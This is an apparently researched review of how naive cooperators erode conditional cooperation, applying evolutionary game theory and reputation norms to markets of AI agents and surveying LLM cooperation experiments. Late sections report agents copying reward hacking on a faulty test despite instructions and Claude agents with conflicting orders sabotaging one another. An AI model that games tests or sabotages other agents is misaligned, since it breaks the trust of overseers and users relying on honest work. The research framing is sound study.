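A marketplace operator that screened out every defector would also remove the penalty for being naive. It could restore the penalty by running a few test agents that defect, permanently or in regular drills. The operator would have to keep their results out of any ranking that users consult, so that nobody copied them. It would also have to make them look like ordinary agents, or other agents could learn to retaliate only against them.

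The nearest equivalent to test defectors in these models is a variation that Tkadlec and colleagues tried, in which agents sometimes played a random strategy instead of their own. Others could copy only an agent's usual strategy, so the random behaviour couldn't spread. It still protected cooperation, but generally less well than ordinary mutation. With the three strategies in the table above, it led to high cooperation when the cost was 60% of the benefit, but at 70% it never raised cooperation above one half. One likely reason is that it adds no GTFT agents for others to copy once a population has collapsed. Test defectors would have the same limitation, but they should penalise ALLC more because they always defect, whereas random behaviour is only partly uncooperative.

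The next table shows the effect five permanent test defectors would have in populations of different sizes, with δ = 0.9, β = 1 and no penalty for being conditional. The totals include the test agents.

| Agents | Chance that one naive cooperator takes over, no test defectors | Same chance, five test defectors | Points a TFT agent loses to them per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5% | 0.8% | 0.55 |
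| 100 | 1% | 0.06% | 0.11 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.005% | 0.01 |

Five test defectors make a takeover far less likely in every case. They reduce each TFT agent's income by about a third of 1% among 1,000 agents, but by 18% among 20. Drift is stronger in a small population, so test defectors have to make up a much larger share of everyone's partners to overcome it.

A uniform population has the same problem even if it is large. In the earlier example, where 20 companies choose the policies of 1,000 agents, five test defectors would reduce a naive policy's chance of taking over only from 5% to about 4.8%.

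Five test defectors are also too few in a large market if being conditional lowers an agent's payoff, because then their share of the population matters, not just their number. With k = 0.03 and δ = 0.9, a market of 1,000 agents would need 34 test defectors before TFT had any advantage. Test defectors also help little if users can't easily tell which agents earn more. With β = 0.1 instead of 1, five test defectors among 100 agents reduce the chance of a takeover only from 1% to 0.84%.

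Using defectors to offset the loss from checking imposes a large loss of its own. In the first example, with δ = 0.75, the TFT agents lose 0.09 points per round to defectors to make up for a 0.03-point loss from checking. An operator that could eliminate the loss from checking would save them that 0.03 without imposing the larger loss, though it would still have to deal with neutral drift. The operator could return the test agents' earnings to users, but only as an equal payment to everyone, because refunds that matched each user's losses would cancel the penalty on naive cooperators.

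Test agents would also need to defect in more than one way. At δ = 0.75, tit-for-two-tats (TF2T), which overlooks single defections, earns only 0.19 points per round less than TFT against a constant defector. Against an agent that defects every other round, it earns 0.43 less. But that agent would penalise ALLC less than a constant defector does, by 0.43 points instead of 0.75. If the drills used only one pattern of defection, agents could still drift towards leniency against another.

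If a population had already collapsed, the operator would need to add conditional cooperators instead. At δ = 0.9, making slightly more than one eighteenth of a large population permanent TFT agents would make TFT worth copying again, so the operator would not have to wait for enough TFT agents to arise by chance.

Test defectors may still be a weaker remedy than letting agents choose their partners. *Partner Choice Drives the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity* compares the two in simulations where agents use their partners' records to decide whether to help them. With randomly assigned partners, 52% of decisions were cooperative. This share rose somewhat when the simulations included individuals that had inherited a cooperative strategy but could only defect. It rose to 96% with partner choice and no such defectors.

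## Does reputation remove the problem?

Tit-for-tat (TFT) works only between agents that meet again. In a large market, most pairs may deal with each other just once, so an agent that wants to cooperate conditionally has to look up how its partner treated others. Cooperation based on such records, called indirect reciprocity, can keep defectors (ALLD) out. Whether it also stops naive cooperators (ALLC) from spreading depends on how refusing to help a defector affects an agent's record.

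### The donor game

Researchers usually study indirect reciprocity with the donor game, a one-sided version of the donation game. Each round randomly pairs a donor with a recipient. The donor either pays c to give the recipient b or does nothing, and observers then update the donor's reputation, which is usually either good or bad. *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions* describes an experiment in which Swiss students played the game under pseudonyms. Giving cost the donor 2 francs and brought the recipient 4, and donors could see what the recipient had done in earlier rounds. Murase and Hilbe (2024) point out in *Indirect reciprocity under opinion synchronization* that people tend to help those with a good reputation more often. Researchers have since run the game with language models.

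The discriminator, the counterpart of TFT in this game, helps recipients with a good reputation and refuses the rest. The rules for assigning reputations mostly agree that a donor who helps a good recipient earns a good reputation and one who refuses to help earns a bad reputation, but they disagree about how to judge donors who face a bad recipient.

Suppose a discriminator and a naive cooperator, both in good standing, each meet a recipient in bad standing. With b = 3 and c = 1, the discriminator refuses to help and loses nothing, while the naive cooperator helps and loses 1 point. Each then becomes the recipient and meets a discriminator, which gives 3 points to a partner in good standing and nothing to one in bad standing.

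| Rule | Reputation after refusing | Reputation after helping | Discriminator's total | Naive cooperator's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring | Bad | Good | 0 | 2 |
| Shunning | Bad | Bad | 0 | −1 |
| Staying | Unchanged (good) | Unchanged (good) | 3 | 2 |
| Simple Standing | Good | Good | 3 | 2 |
| Stern Judging | Good | Bad | 3 | −1 |

The naive cooperator comes out ahead under only one of the five norms, Scoring. Under Staying and Simple Standing, the discriminator can refuse to help without being penalized, so the discriminator finishes ahead by the 1 point it saved. Under Stern Judging, the naive cooperator is also penalized for helping, and the gap grows to 4 points. Pacheco, Santos and Chalub (2006), in *Stern-Judging*, found that this norm emerged from selection and mutation in their model.

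### How naive cooperators get in

Under Scoring, helping improves a donor's reputation by the same amount whoever the recipient is. A donor should therefore help everyone if that improvement is worth more than c, and no one if it is worth less. Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2019) conclude in *Simple Records Support Robust Indirect Reciprocity* that discriminating between recipients is optimal only when the improvement is worth exactly c.

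Mistakes make this worse. When a discriminator gets a bad reputation by accident, the next discriminator refuses to cooperate with it and gets a bad reputation for refusing, and so on. If mistakes turn good reputations bad as often as the reverse, only half of a population of discriminators has a good reputation in the long run, however rare the mistakes are. The discriminators then earn 1 point per round on average, while a lone naive cooperator among them earns almost 2. Two TFT agents that retaliate against each other have the same problem, but here it affects a whole population.

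Scoring can look safer than this in models without naive cooperators. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) finds that discriminators are stable under Scoring if and only if γq > c/b, where γ is the weight agents put on future rewards, q is the chance that they can see a partner's reputation, and c and b are the cost and benefit of helping. With γ = 0.9 and b = 3c, seeing 38% of reputations would be enough. But the agents in the paper's simulation always refused bad recipients and learned only whether to help good ones, so none of them could become a naive cooperator.

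*The evolution of conditional moral assessment in indirect reciprocity* (Sasaki, Okada and Nakai, 2017) finds that when discriminators, naive cooperators and defectors are all present under Scoring, there is a line of mixtures in which everyone earns the same. The population drifts along this line until it reaches a point from which defectors take over. Under the other four rules, discriminators do better than naive cooperators. The naive cooperators die out, and the population ends up with only discriminators or only defectors.

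A rare defector soon gets a bad reputation and receives help only from naive cooperators. If they make up a share x of the population, the defector earns bx, while the residents earn about b − c. Defectors can therefore invade when x exceeds 1 − c/b, the same threshold as in a repeated game that never ends. A reputation rule doesn't change this threshold and can only make it harder for naive cooperators to reach it.

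Reputation protects better against naive cooperators when agents meet partners with bad reputations more often. If everyone sees the same reputations and 1% of them are wrong, a lone naive cooperator earns about 0.01 points per round less than the discriminators under Simple Standing, and 0.04 less under Stern Judging. In a population of 100 with β = 1, its chance of taking over falls from the neutral 1% to 0.6% under Simple Standing, and to below 0.1% under Stern Judging. Simple Standing gives weak protection here because it only allows agents to refuse partners with bad reputations, and there are few such partners.

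Simple Standing and Stern Judging belong to the "leading eight", a set of rules that Ohtsuki and Iwasa identified in the 2000s as able to sustain cooperation when reputations are public. Each rule specifies how to judge actions and how to act. Under all eight, an agent earns a good reputation by helping someone good, even if its own reputation was bad, and a bad one by refusing to. A good agent can refuse to help a bad one and stay good. Three other cases can each be judged good or bad, which gives 2³ = 8 rules, labelled L1 to L8. Simple Standing is L3 and Stern Judging is L6.

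Peña, Garcia and Handfield (2026), in *Cooperation thrives when moral judgment matches moral conduct*, tested the eight as part of a search through 1,048,576 combinations of a rule for acting and a rule for judging. All eight are stable in every prisoner's dilemma they considered. L1, L3, L4 and L7, which approve when a good agent helps a bad one, fail in stag hunts, where an agent does best by matching its partner's move. When a discriminator meets a cooperative agent with an undeserved bad reputation, it defects and earns T, while a naive cooperator earns R. In a stag hunt, unlike a prisoner's dilemma, R is higher than T, so naive cooperators invade unless observers condemn their help. L2, L5, L6 and L8 condemn it, so a market whose agents face several kinds of exchange would have more reason to adopt one of these four.

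### When agents judge for themselves

All of this assumes that agents agree on who is good. If they form their own opinions and sometimes misjudge what they see, the ranking of the rules changes.

Fujimoto and Ohtsuki (2023), in *Evolutionary stability of cooperation in indirect reciprocity under noisy and private assessment*, modelled a large population in which everyone watches every interaction but makes independent mistakes in judging it. They compared all 16 rules that use only the donor's action and the recipient's reputation. Stern Judging is never stable, because disagreements accumulate until half the population considers any given agent good, even a defector. Simple Standing can be stable, and with a 10% error rate it is stable when the benefit is between 1.92 and 4.38 times the cost. Agents that use Scoring invade below that range, and agents that approve of everyone invade above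 it.

The agents that approve of everyone in this model are not quite naive cooperators, because they misjudge one partner in ten and refuse to help it. This damages their reputation, as it does the residents'. An agent that ignores reputations never makes that mistake, and it is harder to keep out of the population.

In a second paper, *Evolutionary stability of cooperation by the leading eight norms in indirect reciprocity* (2023), Fujimoto and Ohtsuki tested the leading eight against ALLC and ALLD. The table shows their results.

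| Rules | A good agent helps a bad one | A bad agent helps a bad one | Cooperation when misjudgements are rare | Resists both ALLC and ALLD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1, L3, L4, L7 | Good | Depends on the rule | Nearly full | When b/c is between 1 and 2 |
| L2, L5 | Bad | Good | About 80% | Over a wider range |
| L6 | Bad | Bad | Half | Never |
| L8 | Bad | Bad | Less than half | Not unless b/c is above roughly 5 to 10 |

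The upper limit of 2 in the first row comes from comparing what the two strategies earn. Let e be the small chance that an observer misjudges someone. A naive cooperator has a bad reputation only with the share e of observers who misjudged it. A discriminator is misjudged just as often, but it also sometimes refuses a partner whom it alone considers bad, and almost everyone else condemns the refusal. On average, a share 2e of the population thinks badly of it. Discriminators therefore earn (1 − 2e)(b − c) and a lone naive cooperator earns (1 − e)b − c, so the naive cooperator does better when b > 2c.

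With b = 3, c = 1 and 1% errors, discriminators earn 1.96 and the naive cooperator earns 1.97. A larger benefit raises the invasion threshold, but it also makes a good reputation more valuable, which helps naive cooperators because they have the better reputation.

L2 and L5 resist naive cooperators better because they condemn a good donor for helping a bad recipient, but this also spreads disagreement. Suppose two observers watch a good donor help a recipient, and one of them wrongly believes that the recipient is bad. Under Simple Standing, both still approve of the donor, so the disagreement doesn't spread. Under L2, L5, L6 or L8, the mistaken observer now thinks badly of the donor too, and may later refuse to help it. L2 and L5 limit the damage by letting an agent with a bad reputation recover by helping anyone. Under L6 and L8, an observer approves of such help only if it considers the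 recipient good, so disagreements keep accumulating.

### What shared opinions change

Murase and Hilbe explain the gap between the two kinds of model by how closely opinions agree. At one extreme, only one observer sees each interaction, so opinions are independent. Suppose that Alice decides whether to help Bob while Charlie watches. Charlie will judge her by his own opinion of Bob, about which hers tells her nothing. All that matters for her reputation is how often she helps. If a rare newcomer helps with probability p, its payoff is

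(bP − c)p + constant,

where P is the amount by which helping raises the chance that others will help it in return. The best p is 1 if bP exceeds c and 0 if it is smaller. ALLC or ALLD is therefore always a best reply, and no population of discriminators is evolutionarily stable. Schmid, Ekbatani and colleagues (2023) argue that finer scores than good and bad can help when information is imperfect, as their title *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information* indicates. Murase and Hilbe's result holds for any number of reputation levels, though, as long as opinions are independent.

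Agents that help at random can enter even where ALLC and ALLD can't. In a simulation with 100 agents and 2% errors, Simple Standing agents that relied on solitary observers cooperated 87.5% of the time. An agent that helps 87.5% of the time, whoever the recipient is, looks exactly like them and earns the same however common it becomes, so it can spread by neutral drift. A population of only these random helpers has no defence against defectors, which receive as much help as everyone else and give none.

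When everyone watched every interaction, the same agents cooperated 96% of the time and earned more than agents that cooperated at random at the same rate. When they refused to cooperate, it was now mostly with partners whom others also considered bad, so observers could tell a justified refusal from a random one. But naive cooperators still had an advantage while they were rare.

That advantage shrinks as they spread, since fewer discriminators are left to reward a good reputation. If z is the share of discriminators and misjudgements are rare, naive cooperators earn about

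e[bz − c(1 + z)]

more than discriminators when everyone watches. This is zero when z = c/(b − c), and the population settles there in a stable mixture of the two. The next table compares the share of naive cooperators in that mixture with the share at which defectors can invade.

| Benefit-to-cost ratio | Naive cooperators in the mixture | Invasion threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 75% | 80% |
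| 10 | 89% | 90% |

The mixture keeps defectors out, but at high ratios a small chance fluctuation would be enough to let them in. With independent opinions, the same kind of calculation puts the mixture almost exactly at the threshold. In earlier models, a mixture of Simple Standing and ALLC withstands ALLD, but Murase and Hilbe say it is unknown whether it also withstands other strategies, such as random cooperators.

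Gossip can bring agents' opinions together. In a model by Kawakatsu and colleagues that Murase and Hilbe reanalyse, agents copy each other's opinions between rounds. With 2% errors and a benefit three times the cost of helping, Stern Judging becomes stable in a population of 100 once agents have replaced each opinion about ten times between rounds. Even then, they help only 60% of the time, though more gossip raises that figure. A marketplace could instead publish one official score for each agent. Everyone would then share the operator's mistakes, but shared mistakes harm cooperation less than private disagreements do. CoopEval tests reputation scores with language models.

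### What a simple record can support

Even to assign an official score, an observer must judge whether a refusal was justified, which requires knowing the recipient's reputation. That reputation depends on how the recipient treated its earlier partners, on those partners' reputations, and so on. Clark and colleagues doubt that many societies have this information. They ask what agents can achieve when each agent's record shows only how often it has defected.

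In their model, two agents cooperate if both have fewer than K recorded defections, and otherwise both defect. Agents leave the market at random and new ones arrive with a clean record. Noise sometimes adds a defection to the record of an agent that cooperated. Two quantities decide whether cooperation can last: the gain from cheating a cooperator, g = (T − R)/(R − P), and the loss from cooperating with a defector, l = (P − S)/(R − P). When agents stay for a long time and noise is rare, these strategies support cooperation only if

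g < l/(1 + l).

With the payoffs used here, g and l are both 1/2 and the right-hand side is 1/3, so the condition fails. Clark and colleagues show that when g equals l, as it does in every donation game, such records can't support any cooperation that agents strictly prefer to maintain. If S were −4 instead of 0, l would be 2.5, and up to 71% of agents could be in good standing at any time.

The loss from cooperating with a defector, l, must be high because agents are otherwise tempted to cooperate naively. An agent that is one defection short of K and meets a partner with a bad record is supposed to defect, which will ruin its own record. It could protect its record by cooperating, so defecting is worthwhile only if l is large. Simple records therefore suit exchanges in which a victim loses much more than a cheat gains, such as handing over confidential data.

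An AI marketplace could log every exchange and compute reputations from the complete history rather than from counts alone. It would still have to determine whether each agent had delivered what it promised.

### Cooperators who do not punish

Some groups deter defectors by fining them instead of withholding help, and there the counterparts of naive cooperators are members who cooperate but never punish. Economists call them second-order free riders, because they benefit from deterrence without contributing to it. Murase and Hilbe use the same term for an agent that always helps in the donor game. Okada (2020), in *Two ways to overcome the three social dilemmas of indirect reciprocity*, likewise says that one reason not to cooperate with everyone is that doing so benefits free riders.

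Suppose agents play the donation game once with each partner, with b = 3 and c = 1, and punishers give up 0.5 points to take 2 points from a partner that defects. A defector saves 1 point but loses 2 if its partner is a punisher, so defecting scores higher on average than cooperating once punishers make up less than half of the population. Without defectors, punishers and non-punishers score the same and their shares drift, as with TFT and ALLC. Occasional defectors slow the spread of naive cooperators in a TFT population, because TFT gains by withholding cooperation from them, but they speed up the loss of punishers, which lose 0.5 points each time they punish.

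One reply is that the group can also fine agents that don't punish defectors. An agent that lets a defector go saves 0.5 points. If an onlooker sees this, and a share z of onlookers would fine the agent 2 points for it, the agent expects to lose 2z points, so it does better by punishing whenever z is above one quarter. Onlookers would save very little by skipping this second fine, because it is rarely needed. If 1% of agents defect and 1% of their partners let them go, an onlooker to every exchange would save only 0.00005 points per exchange. Stern Judging applies the same idea without fines, by giving a bad reputation to agents that help those with bad reputations.

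Both kinds of sanction require agreement about what happened. Murase and Hilbe cite work by Dalkiran and colleagues, which suggests that a group can punish a violation only if its members have common knowledge of it. A group can sanction non-punishers only when it sees them let a defector go unpunished, so their share of the population can drift upwards without penalty until the next defector arrives.

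## Do deployed AI agents fit the model, and are any of them naive?

The theory assumes a population that changes through copying, chance and mutation, whether agents judge their partners from experience or from a public record. Each process has a rough counterpart among deployed AI agents, though the entries in the table are mostly inferences from how people choose and run software.

| Part of the model | Counterpart among AI agents | Where the match is weak |
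|---|---|---|
| Selection | Users and firms switch to agents that earn more | Users often can't see what other agents earn |
| Mutation | New model releases and edited prompts | One release can change many agents at once |
| Neutral drift | Choices made for brand, habit or convenience | Such choices may follow fashion or price rather than chance |
| Cost of being conditional | Extra computation and testing to check a partner's work | The cost varies with what the agents trade |
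| Population size | Number of independent decisions about policy | A few developers may make most of them |

Drift is the hardest part of the model to match to deployed agents. Users who choose agents by brand or habit can shift market shares as chance would, but only if their choices are unrelated to how the agents treat their partners. Choices based on price may not be. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. In the cooperation games, Anthropic's two cheap Haiku models cooperated about 40% of the time and its four larger models about 70%. OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano and GPT-5 Mini cooperated 1.5% and 6.3% of the time, compared with 48.4% for the larger GPT-5.4. Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro cooperated at nearly the same rate. Users who chose the cheaper Anthropic or OpenAI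 models would have moved the population towards defection, not naive cooperation.

Checking a partner takes effort and can still fail. In an experiment from Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), an agent chose routes using reports from four scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. The reports overlapped, so the agent could catch the liar by comparing them. At higher rates of lying, Claude Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%. An agent that doesn't notice its partner is dishonest will keep cooperating, even if its policy is to retaliate.

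Agents enter a market with "no colleague who remembers them", according to Anthropic. A tit-for-tat (TFT) agent that keeps no record of past partners starts every meeting by cooperating. If each meeting is a single exchange, a returning defector can exploit it every time, just as it would exploit a naive cooperator (ALLC).

### One update can change many agents

In the theory, a new strategy starts with one agent and has to spread, but a model update can start with the whole market share of the version it replaces. The update may also change behaviour substantially. In Affonso's results, cooperation fell from 50.3% in GPT-4o Mini to 6.3% in GPT-5 Mini, and rose from 8.3% in Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% in Gemini 3 Flash. A firm that upgraded its agents for other reasons would also have changed how they treated their partners.

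Suppose every agent in a market plays TFT, 70% of them run on one model, and δ, the chance of another round, is 0.9. If an update removes that model's tendency to retaliate, the share of naive cooperators jumps from zero to 70%, past the invasion threshold x* of 63%. Among 1,000 independent agents, drift would need hundreds of turnovers to raise the share that far.

Defectors (ALLD) could now invade, but they wouldn't take over, because TFT recovers at this δ as long as it still makes up more than one eighteenth of the population. Defectors could take over only if nearly all the agents lost their ability to retaliate. That could happen if one model had almost the whole market, or if several developers made similar changes.

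An update could also turn agents directly into defectors. If it did this to the same 70%, the defectors would earn 1.09 points per round and the remaining TFT agents 1.53, so users would have a reason to switch back to TFT. But if the remaining 30% were naive cooperators, the defectors would earn 1.9 and the cooperators 0.9. Naive cooperators therefore make a market less able to recover from a bad update, even if their spread has done no harm so far.

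Agents that share a model also tend to act alike. When Anthropic asked 30 agents to build a game together, 18 independently gave their branch of the code the same name. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with communication, agents on the same model all defected at the same time. The usual theory of mistakes assumes that agents make them independently. If two TFT agents defect by mistake in the same round, each copies the other and both keep defecting, earning 1 point per round instead of the 2 they would average if they took turns defecting. Two naive cooperators, or two agents playing win-stay, lose-shift (WSLS), would cooperate again in the next round. Shared mistakes therefore increase naive cooperators' advantage over TFT. Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more than those in its experiments, because they will have different backgrounds and won't all run on Claude.

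Unlike genes, developers can test an update before releasing it, withdraw it if it goes wrong, or agree with competitors on how agents should respond to cheating. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) predicts that developers will train agents for multi-agent work instead of relying on elaborate prompts. Mutation would then no longer be purely random. Developers could use such training to preserve retaliation, but they could also lose it by accident. If agents practise only with cooperative partners, a conditional policy and a naive one earn the same reward, so the training doesn't favour the conditional one. This would be neutral drift inside a single company, before any user had chosen an agent.

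### High cooperation rates can mislead

A model that cooperates often may still retaliate when a partner defects. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) reports seven evolutionary tournaments that included language models. The first six also included ten classic strategies, such as TFT and WSLS, and started with two copies of each of 12 types. In each of five phases, every agent played every other, and types that scored well gained copies in the next phase. The payoffs were the ones used here, except that exploiting a cooperator earned 5 points instead of 4. The models, all since replaced by newer ones, were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Flash and, in the last tournament, Claude 3 Haiku.

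The harshest tournament gave each match a 75% chance of ending after every round. GPT-4o mini, which Payne and Alloui-Cros regard as an almost pure cooperator in this setting, cooperated in 95.7% of its moves and was eliminated by the third phase. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated in 2.2% and finished with 16 of the 24 places. However, TFT and its generous version died out in the same phase as GPT-4o mini. In matches this short, a defector averages 4 points per round against TFT, while two cooperators earn 3 each, so the ability to retaliate could not have prevented elimination.

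Most of these matches ended before GPT-4o mini could respond to a defection. When it could respond, it retaliated five times out of six. In three tournaments with longer matches, it retaliated between 77% and 85% of the time, and in the last tournament, 53%. It was a conditional cooperator that kept opening with cooperation even when the game was too short for that to be worthwhile.

Claude 3 Haiku was more lenient. In the last tournament, where it played mostly against other models, it cooperated 63% of the time just after a partner had exploited it, and 40% of the time after both had defected. If it had cooperated at the same rates against a constant defector, the defector would have earned about 3.3 points per round, more than the 3 that two cooperators each earn. With the lower payoff of 4 for exploiting a cooperator, the defector would have earned only 2.7. Such leniency can let defectors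 into a population that contains no strictly naive cooperators.

### How models respond to defection

A model's response to defection is therefore a better test of naivety than its cooperation rate. Affonso measured this response by having models play ten-round games against fixed strategies, and some models also played each other. The table compares five of the models with the two theoretical strategies.

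| Agent | Cooperates after partner cooperates | Cooperates after partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| ALLC | 100% | 100% |
| TFT | 100% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.2% | 1.5% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 22.2% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% |

Affonso sorts models into reciprocators, grudge-holders that almost never forgive, and unconditional defectors. LLaMA 3.3 70B fits none of these categories. Affonso did not need a category for unconditional cooperators. The larger models played each fixed opponent only once per game, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the gap between the two columns is large for the models that cooperate most.

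*Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* also reports that models playing against 240 classic strategies were generous but retaliated when provoked, and detected changes in an opponent's strategy within a few rounds. In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026), four models were told to write cooperative strategies. Even these strategies cooperated with aggressive ones only 3% to 63% of the time, compared with at least 99% of the time with each other.

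### How often models play each strategy

A different experiment found much more behaviour resembling ALLC. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) had six commercial models play ten-round games against copies of themselves, in five languages and with payoffs multiplied by factors from 0.01 to 1,000. They then compared each agent's moves with four strategies. The table covers 24,000 records, one for each agent in each game.

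| Strategy | Closest match | Only exact match |
|---|---|---|
| ALLC | 47.1% | 11.1% |
| ALLD | 31.0% | 11.0% |
| WSLS | 12.4% | 0.3% |
| TFT | 9.5% | 0.5% |

The first column overstates how naive the models were. In about 17% of the records, the agent always cooperated and its partner gave it no reason to do otherwise, so ALLC, TFT and WSLS all fitted equally well. Another 60% fitted no strategy exactly, and a classifier trained on simulated games picked the nearest one.

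The 11.1% in the second column is better evidence of naivety. These agents cooperated in all ten rounds even though their partner defected early enough for them to respond. But their instructions may explain part of this. The prompt described a criminal interrogation and told each agent that it was either cooperative or selfish. Qwen3 235B cooperated 7% of the time when told it was cooperative and 80% when told it was selfish. Han and colleagues suspect that it interpreted "cooperative" as helping the interrogators. This model produced about two fifths of all the records that fitted exactly one strategy.

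The results also depended on the scale of the payoffs. Multiplying every payoff by the same number doesn't change the incentives, but the share of Grok 4.20's games closest to ALLC rose from 18% at the smallest scale to 79% at the largest. The same agent might therefore be naive in one market and uncooperative in another. In the five models in the main analysis, an agent's own last move also predicted its next move better than its partner's last move did, whereas TFT copies its partner's last move.

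### Models that keep cooperating with exploiters

Some small open models come closer to ALLC. *SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026) tested five small models in 30-round games against programmed partners. Some partners were generous, while others were extortionate, cooperating just often enough to keep most of the gains for themselves. The instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B cooperated about equally with both kinds. Llama even became more likely to cooperate after a partner exploited it.

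The other three were reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. On average, they cooperated 29 percentage points less with extortionate partners than with generous ones, although one, Olmo 3 7B, hardly distinguished between the two. Reasoning uses extra computation, so this may be a real example of conditional agents being more expensive to run than naive ones. A firm that switched to a cheaper model without reasoning could make its agents naive by accident. But Jung and colleagues compared different models, so something other than reasoning may explain the gap.

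The same study also tested groups of five agents, all running on the same model, in which two were told to keep cooperating and not to retaliate, making them in effect naive cooperators. The other three agents cooperated more than they did in groups without such members when they ran on reasoning models, but less when they ran on instruction-tuned models. The evolutionary model leaves out this influence, since its naive cooperators change what other agents earn but never how they play. In some populations, then, naive cooperators could encourage cooperation while also making exploitation more profitable.

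Some models also cooperate with little regard for incentives. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tested five models in a game where six players start with 40 units each and decide over ten rounds how much to put into a shared pool. If the pool falls short of 120 units, there is a known probability that everyone loses what they have left. Four of the five models contributed about 20 units, an equal share of the target, whether that probability was 10% or 100%. Four also contributed when it was zero, even though contributing could then only leave them with less. Human groups in an earlier version of the game reached the target half the time when the probability was 90%, and never when it was 10%.

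Huynh and colleagues placed each model with five programmed players that never contributed, to see whether it would stop supporting them. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.6 Luna contributed at first but almost completely stopped once the group could no longer reach the target. After that point, Qwen3 235B and Grok 4.20 still contributed another 12 and 11 units on average, respectively, much as naive cooperators would.

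Grok lost money by being generous. Every other model earned more than Grok when they played in the same group, and GPT-5.6 Luna contributed only 10.5 units when it played with five Grok agents. An agent this generous couldn't spread by neutral drift, because users who copy successful agents would tend to drop it.

Selection sometimes favoured a poor replacement. When Huynh and colleagues simulated six agents copying better-paid models, Qwen3 did best, partly because it usually paid nothing in the last round. At a risk of 90%, groups then reached the target 47% of the time, compared with 76% if the models were chosen at random. In a population of 30, however, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which nearly always paid exactly its share, did best at moderate and high risk.

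Models can also be too quick to see hostility. Anthropic gave three copies of the same Claude model conflicting orders, telling each to rewrite the same piece of software in a different language. With every model it tested, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage them. With Mythos 5, 98% of these conflicts ended in a truce, but with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most ended by force or never ended. Such agents have the opposite problem to naive cooperators, because they retaliate against partners that meant no harm.

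### Agents that copy cheating

Agents can also copy one another directly, without any user comparing payoffs. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with one faulty test, which they could pass only by cheating, and told them not to cheat. Agents could see what their teammates had submitted and, in most experiments, whether an automatic check had accepted it.

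In teams using GPT-5.6 Luna, 94% of the agents that saw an accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Even when an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, 34% of the agents that saw one cheated. In networks of 256 agents, where no submission had a label, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Models differed greatly, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 trials where it saw an accepted cheat.

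Cheating on a test differs from defecting against a partner, because the cheating in these experiments didn't harm the other agents. But if defection spread in the same way, defectors could gain imitators while naive cooperators were still well below x*, since that threshold applies only to copying based on payoffs. Agents might then also learn to defect from a public record meant to help them avoid defectors. Vaid didn't test whether agents copy leniency. If they do, naive cooperation would spread faster than it would by drift.

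The copying was also short-lived unless the agent kept its context. Within the same conversation, agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%. This copying leaves the underlying model unchanged, so restarting the agents could undo much of it, whereas an update that made the model itself naive would survive a restart.

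## What happens when populations of AI agents evolve?

Several research groups have let populations of language-model agents evolve. In each generation, the agents play a game and those that earn the most pass on their strategies. None of these experiments isolates the sequence in which naive cooperators (ALLC) replace conditional cooperators and defectors (ALLD) then invade. Most include selfish agents from the start, so they test whether cooperators can hold out against them. Parts of the sequence do appear, including drift between strategies with equal payoffs and cooperators that are too tolerant to stop a free-rider.

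### A donor game over ten generations

Vallinder and Hughes (2024) describe erosion by naive cooperators when they explain their game in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, but they tested the broader question of whether agents learn to cooperate at all.

In each run, 12 agents using the same model started with 10 units each and played 12 rounds. A donor gave up part of its resources, and the recipient got twice that amount. No two agents met twice, so nobody could retaliate directly. But donors saw what share of its resources the recipient had given in the previous round, what share the agent it gave to had given in the round before that, and so on, up to three rounds back. After each game, the six richest agents survived, and six new agents read the survivors' strategies and wrote their own versions. Each run lasted ten generations, and each model had five runs.

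Claude 3.5 Sonnet populations became much more cooperative in three of five runs. The first generation in those three runs gave away between 50% and 54% of its resources on average, compared with 44% and 47% in the other two. GPT-4o populations declined slightly in all five runs. Several Gemini 1.5 Flash populations improved and then crashed. Affonso found that cooperation has shifted widely between model generations, so this ranking is out of date.

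Erosion by naive cooperators would look like a rise followed by a crash, but Vallinder and Hughes don't report whether the Gemini agents had become more lenient beforehand. They print one randomly chosen Claude strategy from the first generation and one from the tenth. In a population using the first strategy, everyone gives 40%, and a recipient that gave nothing last time still gets about 27%. With the tenth-generation strategy, donations climb to a cap of 89%, while a recipient that gave nothing gets 25%. By a rough calculation, a free-rider would end up slightly ahead of its neighbours in the first population and with less than half of their resources in the second. In this one example, evolution made agents more generous and better at discriminating between cooperators and free-riders.

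Discrimination depended on what donors could see. When Vallinder and Hughes cut the record from three rounds to one, cooperation grew less among Claude agents and stopped growing among Gemini agents. With the shorter record, a donor can see that a recipient gave little but not whether the recipient's partner deserved more. The Scoring rule also ignores what the partner deserved, which is why naive cooperators do well under it.

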